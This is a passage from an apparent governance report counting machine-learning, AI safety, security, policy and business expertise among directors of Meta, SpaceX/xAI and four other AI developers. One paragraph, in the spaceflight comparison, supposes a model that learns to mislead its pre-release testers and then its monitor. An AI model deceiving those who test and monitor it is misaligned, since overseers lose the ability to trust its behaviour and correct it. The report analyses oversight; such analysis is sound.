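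Diversification explains why such a board would have few AI specialists, but it is a weaker explanation for having none. Five of Microsoft's eleven nominees (Di Sibio, List, Mason, Rainey and Scharf) made their careers in finance or accounting, and Nasdaq requires an audit committee of only three. Microsoft could replace one of the five with a machine-learning researcher and still have plenty of financial expertise. AI is also now part of both companies' main products rather than one business among many. Nadella's letter presents it as central to the cloud and office products, and Alphabet calls its whole strategy "AI-first". A serious failure in Gemini could reach users through Search, Android and Gmail on the same day.

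The best defence of these boards is that experience with large regulated businesses transfers to AI. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its controls. Scharf took over the bank in 2019, and the Fed did not lift the limit until June 2025. Unlike most machine-learning researchers, he has run a company that could not expand until it fixed its risk management. Safety advocates would like to place the same condition on AI developers.

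Other directors have similar experience. Peterson joined Johnson & Johnson in 2012, when it was recovering from repeated recalls of children's medicines. Engie, which MacGregor runs, has operated nuclear reactors, where staff must report small faults before they combine into large ones. Ferguson was the only Federal Reserve governor in Washington on 11 September 2001 and led the central bank's first response to the attacks. Directors who have been through such events are probably harder to reassure with a polished presentation than those who have only read about them.

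This helps more with some decisions than others. A drug company can trace a faulty batch and take it off the shelves, and Microsoft or Google could likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But both also publish some smaller models, Phi and Gemma, for anyone to download, and neither could recall the copies. A director used to recalls might approve such a release too easily, unless someone explained why a recall would not work.

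Wells Fargo also had an outside judge of when its problem was fixed. If Microsoft paused a model over a safety problem, Scharf or Peterson could insist on keeping it paused until they saw convincing evidence that the problem was fixed. But the directors best able to help them judge that evidence would be Nadella, whose product would be delayed, and Collison, whose company runs the checkout inside Microsoft's AI assistant.

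## What expertise do the boards of Meta and of SpaceX, xAI's owner, have?

All twenty directors of Meta and SpaceX have led or financed companies, but none has worked in machine learning, AI safety or security as a main job. Four of Meta's twelve directors and SpaceX's Elon Musk have run companies that build machine-learning systems. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each hold enough votes to replace everyone else on their boards.

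### Meta's twelve directors

Shareholders elected all twelve of Meta's directors on 27 May 2026, and the company does not appear to have announced a change since. Most of the career facts below come from Meta's April proxy statement.

| Member | Career evidence | Machine learning | AI safety | Security | Policy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, chair and chief executive | Founded Facebook while studying computer science; has testified to Congress | Adjacent | Adjacent | – | Adjacent | Direct |
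| Robert Kimmitt, lead independent director | Lawyer; former deputy Treasury secretary and ambassador to Germany; former Time Warner executive | – | – | – | Direct | Direct |
| Peggy Alford | Finance chief of eBay; former head of sales at PayPal | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founded Netscape and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz; advised Donald Trump's transition team | – | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
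| John Arnold | Energy trader; co-chairs Arnold Ventures, which funds policy research | – | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| Patrick Collison | Co-founded and runs Stripe | Adjacent | – | – | – | Direct |
| John Elkann | Runs the investment company Exor; chairs the carmakers Stellantis and Ferrari | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Andrew Houston | Co-founded and runs the file-storage company Dropbox | Adjacent | – | – | – | Direct |
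| Nancy Killefer | Former McKinsey partner; ran the US Treasury's finances and operations in the late 1990s | – | – | – | Direct | Direct |
| Charles Songhurst | Technology investor; former head of corporate strategy at Microsoft | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Dana White | Runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Tony Xu | Co-founded and runs the delivery company DoorDash | Adjacent | – | – | – | Direct |

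Collison, Houston and Xu are rated "adjacent" because their companies build some of their own machine-learning systems. Stripe's models detect fraud, Dropbox's read the text in scanned documents, and DoorDash's predict delivery times. All three founders have probably had to decide whether a model was good enough to use. But it is much harder to measure how often a chatbot misleads its users than to count wrong delivery predictions, which DoorDash can identify within the hour.

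Collison also co-founded the Arc Institute, a research organisation whose scientists trained Evo 2, a model that predicts and generates DNA sequences. They excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, partly to make it less useful for designing a dangerous virus. Collison may have heard arguments about what a model should not learn. There is no evidence that he took part in the decision, so this report gives him no credit for it under AI safety.

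Andreessen, like Songhurst, knows the industry mainly as an investor. He was a programmer, and as a student he co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, but he has no public record of training models or working closely with the people who do. He has firm opinions on AI safety, and in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) he argued that an AI system could not decide to kill people because it is computer code and has no goals of its own. A sceptic can be useful on a board, but no other director at Meta has the research background to argue with him about the evidence.

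Zuckerberg has written some AI software. At school he and Adam D'Angelo, now a director of OpenAI, made a music player that learned its user's tastes, and in 2016 he spent about 100 hours building an AI assistant for his house. Neither was a main job, so he counts as "adjacent", like most of the other chief executives. The only person in Meta's proxy statement whose degree included a specialisation in AI is Chris Cox, the chief product officer, who is not a director.

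Meta's board judged every director except Zuckerberg independent after reviewing their business ties to the company. Andreessen's firm owned part of WaveForms AI, which Meta bought in 2025. Collison had a stake in a venture fund that Meta invested in. Stripe, Dropbox and DoorDash buy advertising from Meta on its standard terms. These ties look small for companies of this size, but all three independent directors with experience adjacent to machine learning have them.

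### A director who joined management

Meta has added seven directors since the start of 2024, none of them a machine-learning researcher, while spending tens of billions of dollars on AI. Meta (2025) announced the two most recent, Collison and Dina Powell McCormick, in April 2025. They brought the board to fifteen members, three of whom have since left.

Powell McCormick had been a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and a partner at Goldman Sachs. She resigned from the board on 19 December 2025, after eight months, and became Meta's president and vice chairman in January 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who left Anthropic's Trust for a job at the company, and Fidji Simo at OpenAI also moved from overseeing management to joining it. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Joel Kaplan Plans 2027 Exit as Powell McCormick Adds External Affairs* (2026) reported in October that she was also taking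 on external affairs. Meta kept her knowledge of government, but its board lost one of its three members with direct policy experience.

The other two, Hock Tan and Tracey Travis, did not stand for re-election in May. Travis had been finance chief of Estée Lauder, so her departure did not reduce the board's technical knowledge. Tan runs the chip company Broadcom and probably knew more than any other director about the hardware that trains AI models. He also had the largest conflict of interest, because Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025 for components and design work.

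### SpaceX's eight directors

SpaceX had eight directors when it went public in June. Roelof Botha became the ninth on 16 June, and Donald Harrison resigned on 4 November.

| Member | Career evidence | Machine learning | AI safety | Security | Policy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, chair and chief executive | Founded SpaceX and xAI; co-founded OpenAI; runs Tesla; advised President Trump for about four months in 2025 | Adjacent | Adjacent | – | Adjacent | Direct |
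| Gwynne Shotwell, president | Engineer; has run SpaceX's daily operations since 2008 | – | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| Antonio Gracias | Founded the investment firm Valor; worked with Musk's government cost-cutting team in 2025 | – | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| Roelof Botha | Former finance chief of PayPal; led Sequoia Capital until 2025 | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Venture capitalist; Tesla director | – | – | – | – | Direct |
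| Randy Glein | Co-founded the venture firm DFJ Growth | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Steve Jurvetson | Former chip engineer; co-founded Future Ventures; former Tesla director | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Luke Nosek | Co-founded PayPal and the venture firms Founders Fund and Gigafund | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| **Left on 4 November** | | | | | | |
| Donald Harrison | Runs Google's partnerships and acquisitions; former Google lawyer | – | – | – | Direct | Direct |

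Musk's level in AI safety comes from having run a company that employed safety staff. He has publicly worried about advanced AI for more than a decade, and in 2015 he gave $10 million for AI safety research, though funding research is different from doing it. In March 2023, the month xAI was incorporated, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

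Shotwell could arguably be rated "adjacent" in machine learning because SpaceX, where she is president, has owned xAI since February. But there is no evidence that she supervises Grok's engineers, so she gets the lower level, as Robin Washington did at Alphabet. Nosek's old firm, Founders Fund, was an early investor in DeepMind, and he reportedly sat on DeepMind's board, but under the rule neither investing in a lab nor sitting on its board counts as building models.

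| Direct experience in | Meta, all directors (12) | Meta, independent (11) | SpaceX, all directors (8) | SpaceX, independent (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Business | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 |

The last column follows SpaceX's list of independent directors, which leaves out Gracias and is given in Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections*. Subsidiaries of his firm, Valor, have three leases for AI infrastructure linked to xAI, worth about $20.2 billion, according to KFGO, and SpaceX or its affiliates guarantee them all. Gracias probably understands the cost of xAI's computers better than any other outside director, but Valor profits when xAI rents more of them.

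The five directors whom SpaceX considers independent also have old ties to Musk. He hired Botha at PayPal in March 2000, and Nosek was one of PayPal's founders. Ehrenpreis sits on Tesla's board, and Jurvetson used to. Reuters described the board as "stacked with Musk empire loyalists" in a profile carried by Business Reporter.

SpaceX reviewed Ehrenpreis's ties to Tesla before deciding he met Nasdaq's standard. It chose Botha for his experience with public companies and audit committees, according to TechCentral's *Prominent South African investor joins the board of SpaceX* (2026), and his record supports that. Directors who have known Musk for 25 years may also find it easier to tell him he is wrong.

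The best evidence on this point is a court case about Tesla. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package, then worth about $56 billion, partly because the directors on the committee that negotiated it were too close to him. Ehrenpreis chaired the committee and Gracias was a member. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy. The case was about pay, so it is only indirect evidence of how either man would treat a safety problem at xAI.

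Donald Harrison, a Google executive who resigned from SpaceX's board, was its only director who worked for another frontier AI developer. SpaceX said he had no disagreement with the company, while Musk said there were too many conflicts of interest with Alphabet, according to CNA's *Google executive Donald Harrison resigns from SpaceX board*. Both could be true, since Google's Gemini competes with xAI's Grok.

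### xAI's board before the merger

xAI seems to have had only one director. Fortune (2023) named Musk as the sole member of its board in November 2023 and Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's personal fortune, as secretary. A company secretary keeps its records and has no vote on the board. The merger agreement of February 2026, SpaceX's *Exhibit 2.1*, refers to "the sole director of xAI" without naming that person in the clause. It was almost certainly Musk. Whether anyone else served between those dates is unclear, because xAI was private.

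The merger removed no expertise from the board that oversees Grok, because Musk moved with the company. It added directors who know how to audit a budget or question an acquisition, but none of them had worked mainly in machine learning or AI safety.

xAI had more relevant knowledge among its advisers and staff. Fortune listed Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and would have direct experience in both machine learning and AI safety. It is unclear whether he kept the role after the merger.

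By the time SpaceX went public, all eleven of Musk's co-founders at xAI had left, according to Gizmodo. One of them, Christian Szegedy, led the 2013 research that uncovered the image attacks OpenAI's Zico Kolter later worked on. The co-founders do not appear to have been directors, but SpaceX's directors have to rely on engineers for information about Grok, and the people who had known it longest are gone.

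### Does experience with astronauts' safety count?

SpaceX has carried astronauts since 2020, and Musk and Shotwell have overseen that work from the start. Launching people requires managers to decide whether a dangerous system is safe enough, and to delay the launch when it is not.

In April 2019 a Crew Dragon capsule exploded during a ground test. Investigators found that a leaking valve had caused a reaction engineers had not expected, and SpaceX replaced the valves before any crew flew. NASA also required SpaceX to fly the final version of its rocket seven times before astronauts used it. AI developers could learn from both practices, since they often keep changing a model until shortly before its release.

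Aerospace engineers also strictly control changes to a system. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, which xAI blamed on a change to the software around the model that had been live for 16 hours. A team that controlled changes to Grok's instructions as strictly as changes to a rocket would have been more likely to catch the problem in testing.

The case against is mostly about how engineers calculate risk. NASA required the chance of losing a crew to be no higher than 1 in 270 per mission. Suppose a rocket fails once in 100 launches and its escape system fails once in 20 uses. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing the crew is 1/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 2,000. Engineers can estimate both failure rates by testing the parts.

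An AI developer cannot safely multiply its safeguards in the same way. Suppose a developer tests a model for deception before release and monitors it afterwards. A model that has learned to mislead the testers may also mislead the monitor, so both safeguards could fail for the same reason.

NASA also set the safety standard for SpaceX's crew flights and could withhold its approval. No outside body does this for Grok, and Musk and Shotwell's record does not show that they would hold themselves to an equivalent standard. SpaceX develops its uncrewed Starship rocket by launching early versions and learning from the explosions. This works because the area under the flight path is cleared first, whereas a chatbot's failures reach its users.

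Experience of spaceflight safety therefore prepares someone well for running a disciplined release process, but less well for judging whether a model is hiding something. In the comparison, it counts as useful knowledge of risk but not as AI safety expertise, like Charles Scharf's experience of repairing a bank. Counting it as such expertise would not change the second count, because Musk and Shotwell, who have managed astronauts' safety, both work for SpaceX, and none of the five independent directors appears to have that experience.

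### What independent directors can win from a founder

Meta's decision in October to create a new class of shares shows what independent directors can achieve against a controlling founder. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) describes a plan to give every shareholder one new non-voting Class C share for each share they own. If the new shares are worth about as much as the old ones, Zuckerberg could sell all his Class C shares and keep all his votes with about half as much money invested in the company. A special committee of independent directors reviewed the plan and recommended it unanimously. On 20 October, Zuckerberg's holding companies approved it in writing with 56.1% of the votes, so Meta did not need a shareholder meeting.

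Meta says non-voting shares will let it raise money, pay staff and buy companies without diluting anyone's votes. It also argues that Zuckerberg's large stake aligns his interests with other shareholders' and makes paying him unnecessary. His agreement with the company limits when he can sell most of his Class C shares and makes future dividends of Class C shares depend on "extraordinary stock price targets".

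Facebook's directors had approved a similar plan in 2016, after a review by a special committee that included Andreessen and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, now a director of OpenAI. Shareholders sued, and court filings showed that Andreessen had coached Zuckerberg by text message during the negotiations. Facebook defended the committee's work as thorough and fair but dropped the plan in September 2017, days before a trial.

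The committee could bargain with Zuckerberg in 2026 because Delaware law requires directors to approve a change to a company's charter before shareholders vote on it. No law requires him to ask the directors before Meta releases a model. If a machine-learning researcher joined Meta's board and thought a model was unsafe, she could ask for more tests or try to persuade the other directors to demand a vote, but Zuckerberg could remove her and anyone who sided with her.

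Other shareholders could not protect her. In May, a proposal to end Meta's system of shares with unequal voting rights lost by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). Meta's directors had opposed it, arguing that the system lets them and management focus on the long term. If Zuckerberg cast 3.16 billion votes against it, the number his companies could cast in October, about 73% of the other votes for or against supported it.

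Readers have to estimate this because Meta does not publish results by class of share. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged investors to support a proposal that would have required Meta to do so, but that proposal also failed. Meta's directors had replied that its existing disclosures were enough.

By the same estimate, Meta's two AI proposals would have failed in May even without Zuckerberg's votes. About 28% of the other votes supported a report on how the company oversees the use of data in AI, and about 18% supported an assessment of its chatbots' effects on data protection. So Meta's shareholders might not have pressed the board to recruit AI specialists even if the company had no controlling founder.

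SpaceX's purchase of xAI involved a larger conflict of interest. According to the merger agreement, SpaceX's directors approved the purchase unanimously, and both companies' boards found it fair and in the best interests of their shareholders. If Musk was xAI's sole director, he made that judgement for the seller while controlling the buyer. It is unclear whether SpaceX asked a committee of independent directors to review the price.

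The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability, cited the columnist Matt Levine's point that at public companies a merger like this would normally involve such a committee, outside advisers, a shareholder vote and probably a lawsuit. SpaceX was still private, so it had more freedom.

The SpaceX directors were also taking responsibility for Grok's safety. British and European regulators had opened investigations in January into sexualised images Grok had made of real people. A director with a background in AI safety might have asked what xAI had changed since then and how it had tested the fix, though she would have had only one vote.

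Some investors want an end date for Musk's control of SpaceX. In June, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include many pension funds, complained to the company that his extra votes never expire (CII, 2026).

SpaceX is using a more careful process for its next possible deal, a merger with Tesla. Musk said in October that both companies had formed special committees of independent directors to consider it, according to Hindustan Times. He has not named the members. Ehrenpreis sits on both boards, so at most four of SpaceX's five independent directors could judge the deal without also sitting on Tesla's board.

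## How is expertise distributed across the six companies, and which gaps recur?

Sixty-four people oversee the six companies, counting the four trustees who help choose Anthropic's board. Fifty-four of them have led, financed or audited companies as a main job. Only five have direct experience in machine learning, AI safety or security, and three of them sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Of the five, only the retired general Paul Nakasone is independent of management and has a vote on a company's board.

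### The combined count

In both tables below, "2 / 3" means that two members have direct experience, having done the work as a main job, and three others have adjacent experience, having supervised it or worked beside it. The rosters are from early December, before Microsoft's meeting on 8 December. OpenAI's row covers the Foundation's board, which includes everyone on the board of OpenAI Group.

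| Everyone | Members | Machine learning | AI safety | Security | Policy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 3 | 7 / 2 |
| Anthropic, board | 6 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 4 | 6 / 0 |
| Anthropic, Trust | 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Alphabet | 10 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 8 / 2 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 6 | 13 / 0 |
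| Meta | 12 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 12 / 0 |
| xAI (SpaceX's board) | 8 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 8 / 0 |
| **Total** | 64 | 4 / 17 | 3 / 9 | 1 / 5 | 12 / 23 | 54 / 6 |

The next table leaves out executives, other members who are not independent, and the two observers at OpenAI Group.

| Independent members with a vote | Members | Machine learning | AI safety | Security | Policy | Business |
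|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | 8 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 6 / 2 |
| Anthropic, board | 4 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 4 / 0 |
| Anthropic, Trust | 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Alphabet | 7 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 5 / 2 |
| Microsoft | 12 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 5 | 12 / 0 |
| Meta | 11 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 11 / 0 |
| xAI (SpaceX's board) | 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
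| **Total** | 51 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 11 / 14 | 43 / 6 |

OpenAI's zeros for direct experience in machine learning and AI safety depend on which of its boards the table counts. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano vote on the Foundation's board but only observe at OpenAI Group, so counting the Foundation's board would raise both totals to two. The table uses OpenAI Group's board because it hires the chief executive and approves the budget, as the boards of the other five companies do.

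### Machine learning and AI safety

Four people have direct experience in machine learning: Kolter, Christiano, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. All but Brin also have direct experience in AI safety, so the same few people supply the expertise in both fields. Amodei and Brin take part in the work they oversee, while Kolter and Christiano are independent but have no vote at the company.

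Luck is a poor explanation for this. Only 13 of the 64 people fall outside the table of independent voters. If the four machine-learning specialists had landed at random among the 64 places, the chance that all four would be among those 13 is

(13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (64 × 63 × 62 × 61)

or about 1 in 900. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general accounts for Kolter's place among them, but no such rule applies to the other three.

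Adjacent experience in machine learning is more common and more widely spread. Seventeen people have it, and ten of them are independent voters. Three of the ten are at Alphabet, three are at Meta, and the other four are at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They make up a larger share of the independent directors at Alphabet (three of seven) than at Meta (three of eleven).

Half of the ten run companies that are customers of the AI developer they oversee. Bret Taylor's and Adam D'Angelo's firms use OpenAI's models, and three of Meta's directors run companies that buy its advertising. On 8 December John Collison, whose company also does business with Microsoft, is due to replace Reid Hoffman as Microsoft's only independent voting director with this experience. People who run technology companies learn about machine learning by building products with it, so they tend to do business with the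 largest technology companies. The independent directors who know most about the field therefore often have a commercial relationship to declare.

Almost all the people with AI safety experience are insiders. Nine people have adjacent experience, and eight of them are founders or executives who ran an organisation that employed safety staff. The ninth is Richard Fontaine, a trustee at Anthropic, whose think tank has studied the risks of military AI. No other independent voter at the six companies has AI safety experience at either level.

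### Security, policy and business

Nakasone is the only person with direct experience in security. Five others have adjacent experience, three of them also at OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX have nobody with either, and at Anthropic that includes the trustees as well as the directors. The trustees receive advance notice of actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops. Fontaine could advise the other trustees on whether the recipient was politically trustworthy, but no trustee has worked on protecting a model from theft after it leaves the company.

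None of the twelve people with direct policy experience works in a company's management, and all except Christiano are independent voting members. Five of them dealt mainly with economic policy: Ben Bernanke at Anthropic, Roger Ferguson at Alphabet, Penny Pritzker at Microsoft, and Robert Kimmitt and Nancy Killefer at Meta. Two others are lawyers, Nakasone and Fontaine dealt with national security, and Neil Buddy Shah worked on health and social programmes. Chris Liddell knows how a White House runs, and he has worked on several presidential transitions and written a book about them, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*.

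Christiano is the only one of the twelve whose main job in government was AI, although Nakasone set up an AI security centre while he ran the National Security Agency. The boards have people who can explain how a treasury or central bank would react to a crisis, but very few who have written or applied a rule for AI. SpaceX has had no director with direct policy experience since Donald Harrison, a former lawyer at Google, resigned in November.

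All 39 directors of Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX have business experience at the direct level, and only four of the 64 overseers have none at either level: Kolter, Christiano, Fontaine and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. The kind of business varies. Six of SpaceX's eight directors have spent much of their careers at investment firms, and six of Microsoft's thirteen have been finance chiefs, bankers or accountants. Auditing a bank is closer to what AI safety requires than investing in start-ups, because an auditor tries to prevent one large loss, while a start-up investor expects to lose money on most investments and make it back on a few.

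### What changes if one person leaves

The table of everyone has 28 combinations of a body and a field other than business, such as "Meta, security". Sixteen have nobody with direct experience, seven have one person and only five have two or more. In the seven with one person, a single departure would leave the body with no direct experience in that field.

| If this person left | Effect |
|---|---|
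| Paul Nakasone | Direct security experience would fall from one person to none across all six companies |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic would have nobody with direct experience in machine learning or AI safety |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet would have nobody with direct experience in machine learning |
| Kolter or Christiano | OpenAI would fall from two people to one in both fields |
| Kolter and Christiano | Everyone left with direct experience in machine learning or AI safety would be an insider |
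| Richard Fontaine | No independent voter at any company would have AI safety experience at either level |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX's board would have no machine-learning or AI safety experience at either level |

These departures are not equally likely or equally damaging. Brin and Larry Page have most of the votes at Alphabet, so Brin will probably stay as long as he wants to. Shareholders cannot remove Musk without the votes of his own shares. If Amodei left, Anthropic could choose a successor from its other founders, most of whom are machine-learning researchers. Choosing one of those researchers would restore the total number of experts, but the new expert would also be an insider.

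Nakasone, Kolter and Christiano could leave more easily, since they have other careers and no controlling stake. Christiano has already left one such role, at Anthropic's Trust, which has had nobody with similar expertise since. Only OpenAI would still have a safety specialist if one left.

A few appointments would also change these totals quickly. If each of the six companies added one independent director who had researched AI safety, the number of such directors with a vote would rise from 0 of 51 to 6 of 57. That is about 11%, or about half the present share of independent voters with direct policy experience (22%).

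### Which gaps recur

None of the 47 independent voting directors or the four trustees has researched AI safety. OpenAI comes closest, because its two specialists can vote at the Foundation. None of the 51 has done machine learning research either, although Alphabet's Martin Chávez is a borderline case.

If every director is counted, operational cybersecurity, the daily work of defending real systems from attackers, is a more common gap than AI safety. Five of the six companies have no director with direct experience of it, compared with four for AI safety. Boards can buy security advice more easily than AI safety advice, because many firms test and audit networks. Directors with no security background can also ask how many attacks got through, but the count will omit any that nobody noticed. A director who has run a network's defences is more likely to ask about those.

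Biological and chemical risk is not a recurring gap in the same way. The five fields do not include it, so it has to be assessed from the directors' careers. Three independent directors have backgrounds in medicine or the life sciences: Frances Arnold at Alphabet, Sue Desmond-Hellmann at OpenAI and Vas Narasimhan at Anthropic. By comparison, no independent voting director has researched machine learning. Desmond-Hellmann was also running the Gates Foundation in 2017 when it helped to launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics.

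None of the three appears to have worked on biological or chemical weapons as a main job, which is a narrower gap. Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX have no independent scientist of this kind. The directors best informed to oversee a model that could help someone make a weapon are therefore on the boards of the other three companies.

At least eight of the 64 overseers have also held senior jobs in hazardous industries, at companies whose products or plants can kill people. Musk and Gwynne Shotwell run a rocket company, Catherine MacGregor runs a company that operates nuclear reactors, and John Elkann chairs two carmakers. Desmond-Hellmann, Narasimhan, Sandra Peterson and Emma Walmsley come from drug or healthcare companies. The total will fall to seven when Walmsley leaves Microsoft's board on 8 December.

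Under the standard used for AI safety, the eight would have only adjacent experience, because they supervised safety managers rather than doing that job themselves. But six of them are independent voters, compared with one for AI safety, and Alphabet is the only company with nobody on the list, so the comparison does not support calling this a shared gap.

The last possible gap is people who represent workers, users or communities that AI affects. They are harder to count, since a person can represent a group either by being chosen by it or by spending a career serving it. None of the 64 appears to have been chosen for a board seat by such a group. In the second sense, Shah comes closest, having spent years getting cheaper medicines to people in poor countries. Desmond-Hellmann and Meta's John Arnold have led charitable foundations, but a foundation's head usually answers to its donors and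 trustees, not to the people it helps.

American companies rarely reserve board seats for workers, so their absence from these boards is not peculiar to AI, but it is still a choice. In Germany, workers' representatives fill half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the chair, normally chosen by shareholders, can break a tie. MacGregor, a Microsoft director, runs Engie, which has directors elected by its employees, as French law requires of large companies. She could tell Microsoft's other directors how such a board works.

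Kahn reported in October that Anthropic would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which would give to charities and might also support workers who had lost their jobs to automation. The stake would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard gave a few days later. But a fund compensates people after a decision has harmed them, while a director can argue against the decision beforehand. The table therefore supports counting this as a gap, though nobody agrees on who could speak for all of a chatbot's users.

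Five of the six boards have no independent voting director who has experience in AI safety research, has defended computer systems, or was chosen by workers or affected communities. OpenAI has only Nakasone, who fills the computer defense gap.

### How the result compares with outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies in categories that include governance and accountability. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organised the 2023 open letter on pausing AI training that Musk signed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers assign the grades across 37 indicators, largely from public policies, research and company disclosures.

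The index covers Google DeepMind rather than all of Alphabet, and it does not grade Microsoft. The table's third column counts people with direct experience in machine learning or AI safety. The last column counts independent voters with either kind of experience at either level. Both columns combine Anthropic's board and Trust.

| Company | Governance grade, July 2026 | Direct experience, everyone | Any experience, independent voters |
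|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 |
| OpenAI | C | 2 of 11 | 2 of 8 |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | C- | 1 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Meta | D+ | 0 of 12 | 3 of 11 |
| xAI | F | 0 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 0 of 13 | 1 of 12 |

The grades roughly follow the number of people with direct experience, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. They fit the share of independent voters with some knowledge (last column) much less well. Alphabet has the highest share, and Meta's is slightly higher than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, though xAI is last in both rankings. With five companies, even a close match would be weak evidence that expertise affects the grades.

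The index and the career count disagree mainly because they measure different things. The summer 2025 edition of the institute's index had four governance indicators, one on a company's structure and mandate and three on whistleblowing. The 2026 edition also has four, and if they are similar, Anthropic can earn its B for having a Trust that can replace the board and good rules for employees who report problems, whoever the trustees are. That fits Mowshowitz's view of the Trust as a governance body and not a safety body.

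Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta added no directors in the first half of 2026 and two left in May, while xAI went from what was probably a one-person board to SpaceX's much larger one. The reviewers were evidently responding to what the companies did and published, not to the size or expertise of their boards.

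Some of the difference also comes from dates and disclosure. The index appeared in July, two months before Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation and three before Stubbs joined Anthropic's Trust. Axios reported that xAI was one of four companies that did not complete the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about it. A private company that discloses little about itself probably loses marks in the index, just as a director who discloses little about past work gets a lower level under the career rule. The two methods may agree about xAI partly because they share this weakness.

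Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises large investors on how to vote, scores listed companies on their boards, pay, shareholder rights and audits. Unequal voting rights lower Alphabet's and Meta's scores, regardless of what their directors know. ISS also considers how many directors have experience in information security, but neither it nor the institute appears to count directors who have researched AI safety.

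### Counting adjacent experience in full

The rule's strict definition of direct experience may exaggerate the gaps. Someone who has supervised machine-learning engineers for ten years could be a better overseer than someone who finished a doctorate in the field and never used it. Counting adjacent experience as direct gives the most generous reading of these careers.

| Field | Everyone, direct only | Everyone, direct or adjacent | Independent voters, direct only | Independent voters, direct or adjacent |
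|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 4 (6%) | 21 (33%) | 0 (0%) | 10 (20%) |
| AI safety | 3 (5%) | 12 (19%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (2%) |
| Security | 1 (2%) | 6 (9%) | 1 (2%) | 3 (6%) |
| Policy | 12 (19%) | 35 (55%) | 11 (22%) | 25 (49%) |
| Business | 54 (84%) | 60 (94%) | 43 (84%) | 49 (96%) |

The conclusion about machine learning weakens most when adjacent experience counts fully. A fifth of the independent voters then have some experience of it, and SpaceX is the only company without such a voter, so it would be wrong to say that outside directors in general know nothing about the field. OpenAI has the most people with direct experience, but Alphabet comes first on this wider count, with six of its ten directors, followed by Anthropic's board with three of six.

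Independent AI safety expertise remains scarce even when adjacent experience is counted. Including that experience raises the overall total from three people to twelve, but the twelve include the chief executives of all six companies. The boards look better on this measure mainly because it adds people they are supposed to oversee. Among independent voting directors, the count rises only from zero to one.

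Security expertise also remains scarce, with three independent voting directors who have it, two of them at OpenAI. Nakasone is the only one of the three who has led a security organisation, so counting all three equally overstates the boards' expertise.

Changing the borderline ratings would barely affect these results. If Chávez were rated as having direct experience in machine learning, he would be the only one of the 51 independent voters who did. Rating David Vélez, Robin Vince, Narasimhan and Charles Scharf as "adjacent" because their companies use machine learning would raise the share with some experience of the field from 20% to 27%. Rating Stubbs as "adjacent" in AI safety would raise the number of independent voters with some experience of that field from one to two.

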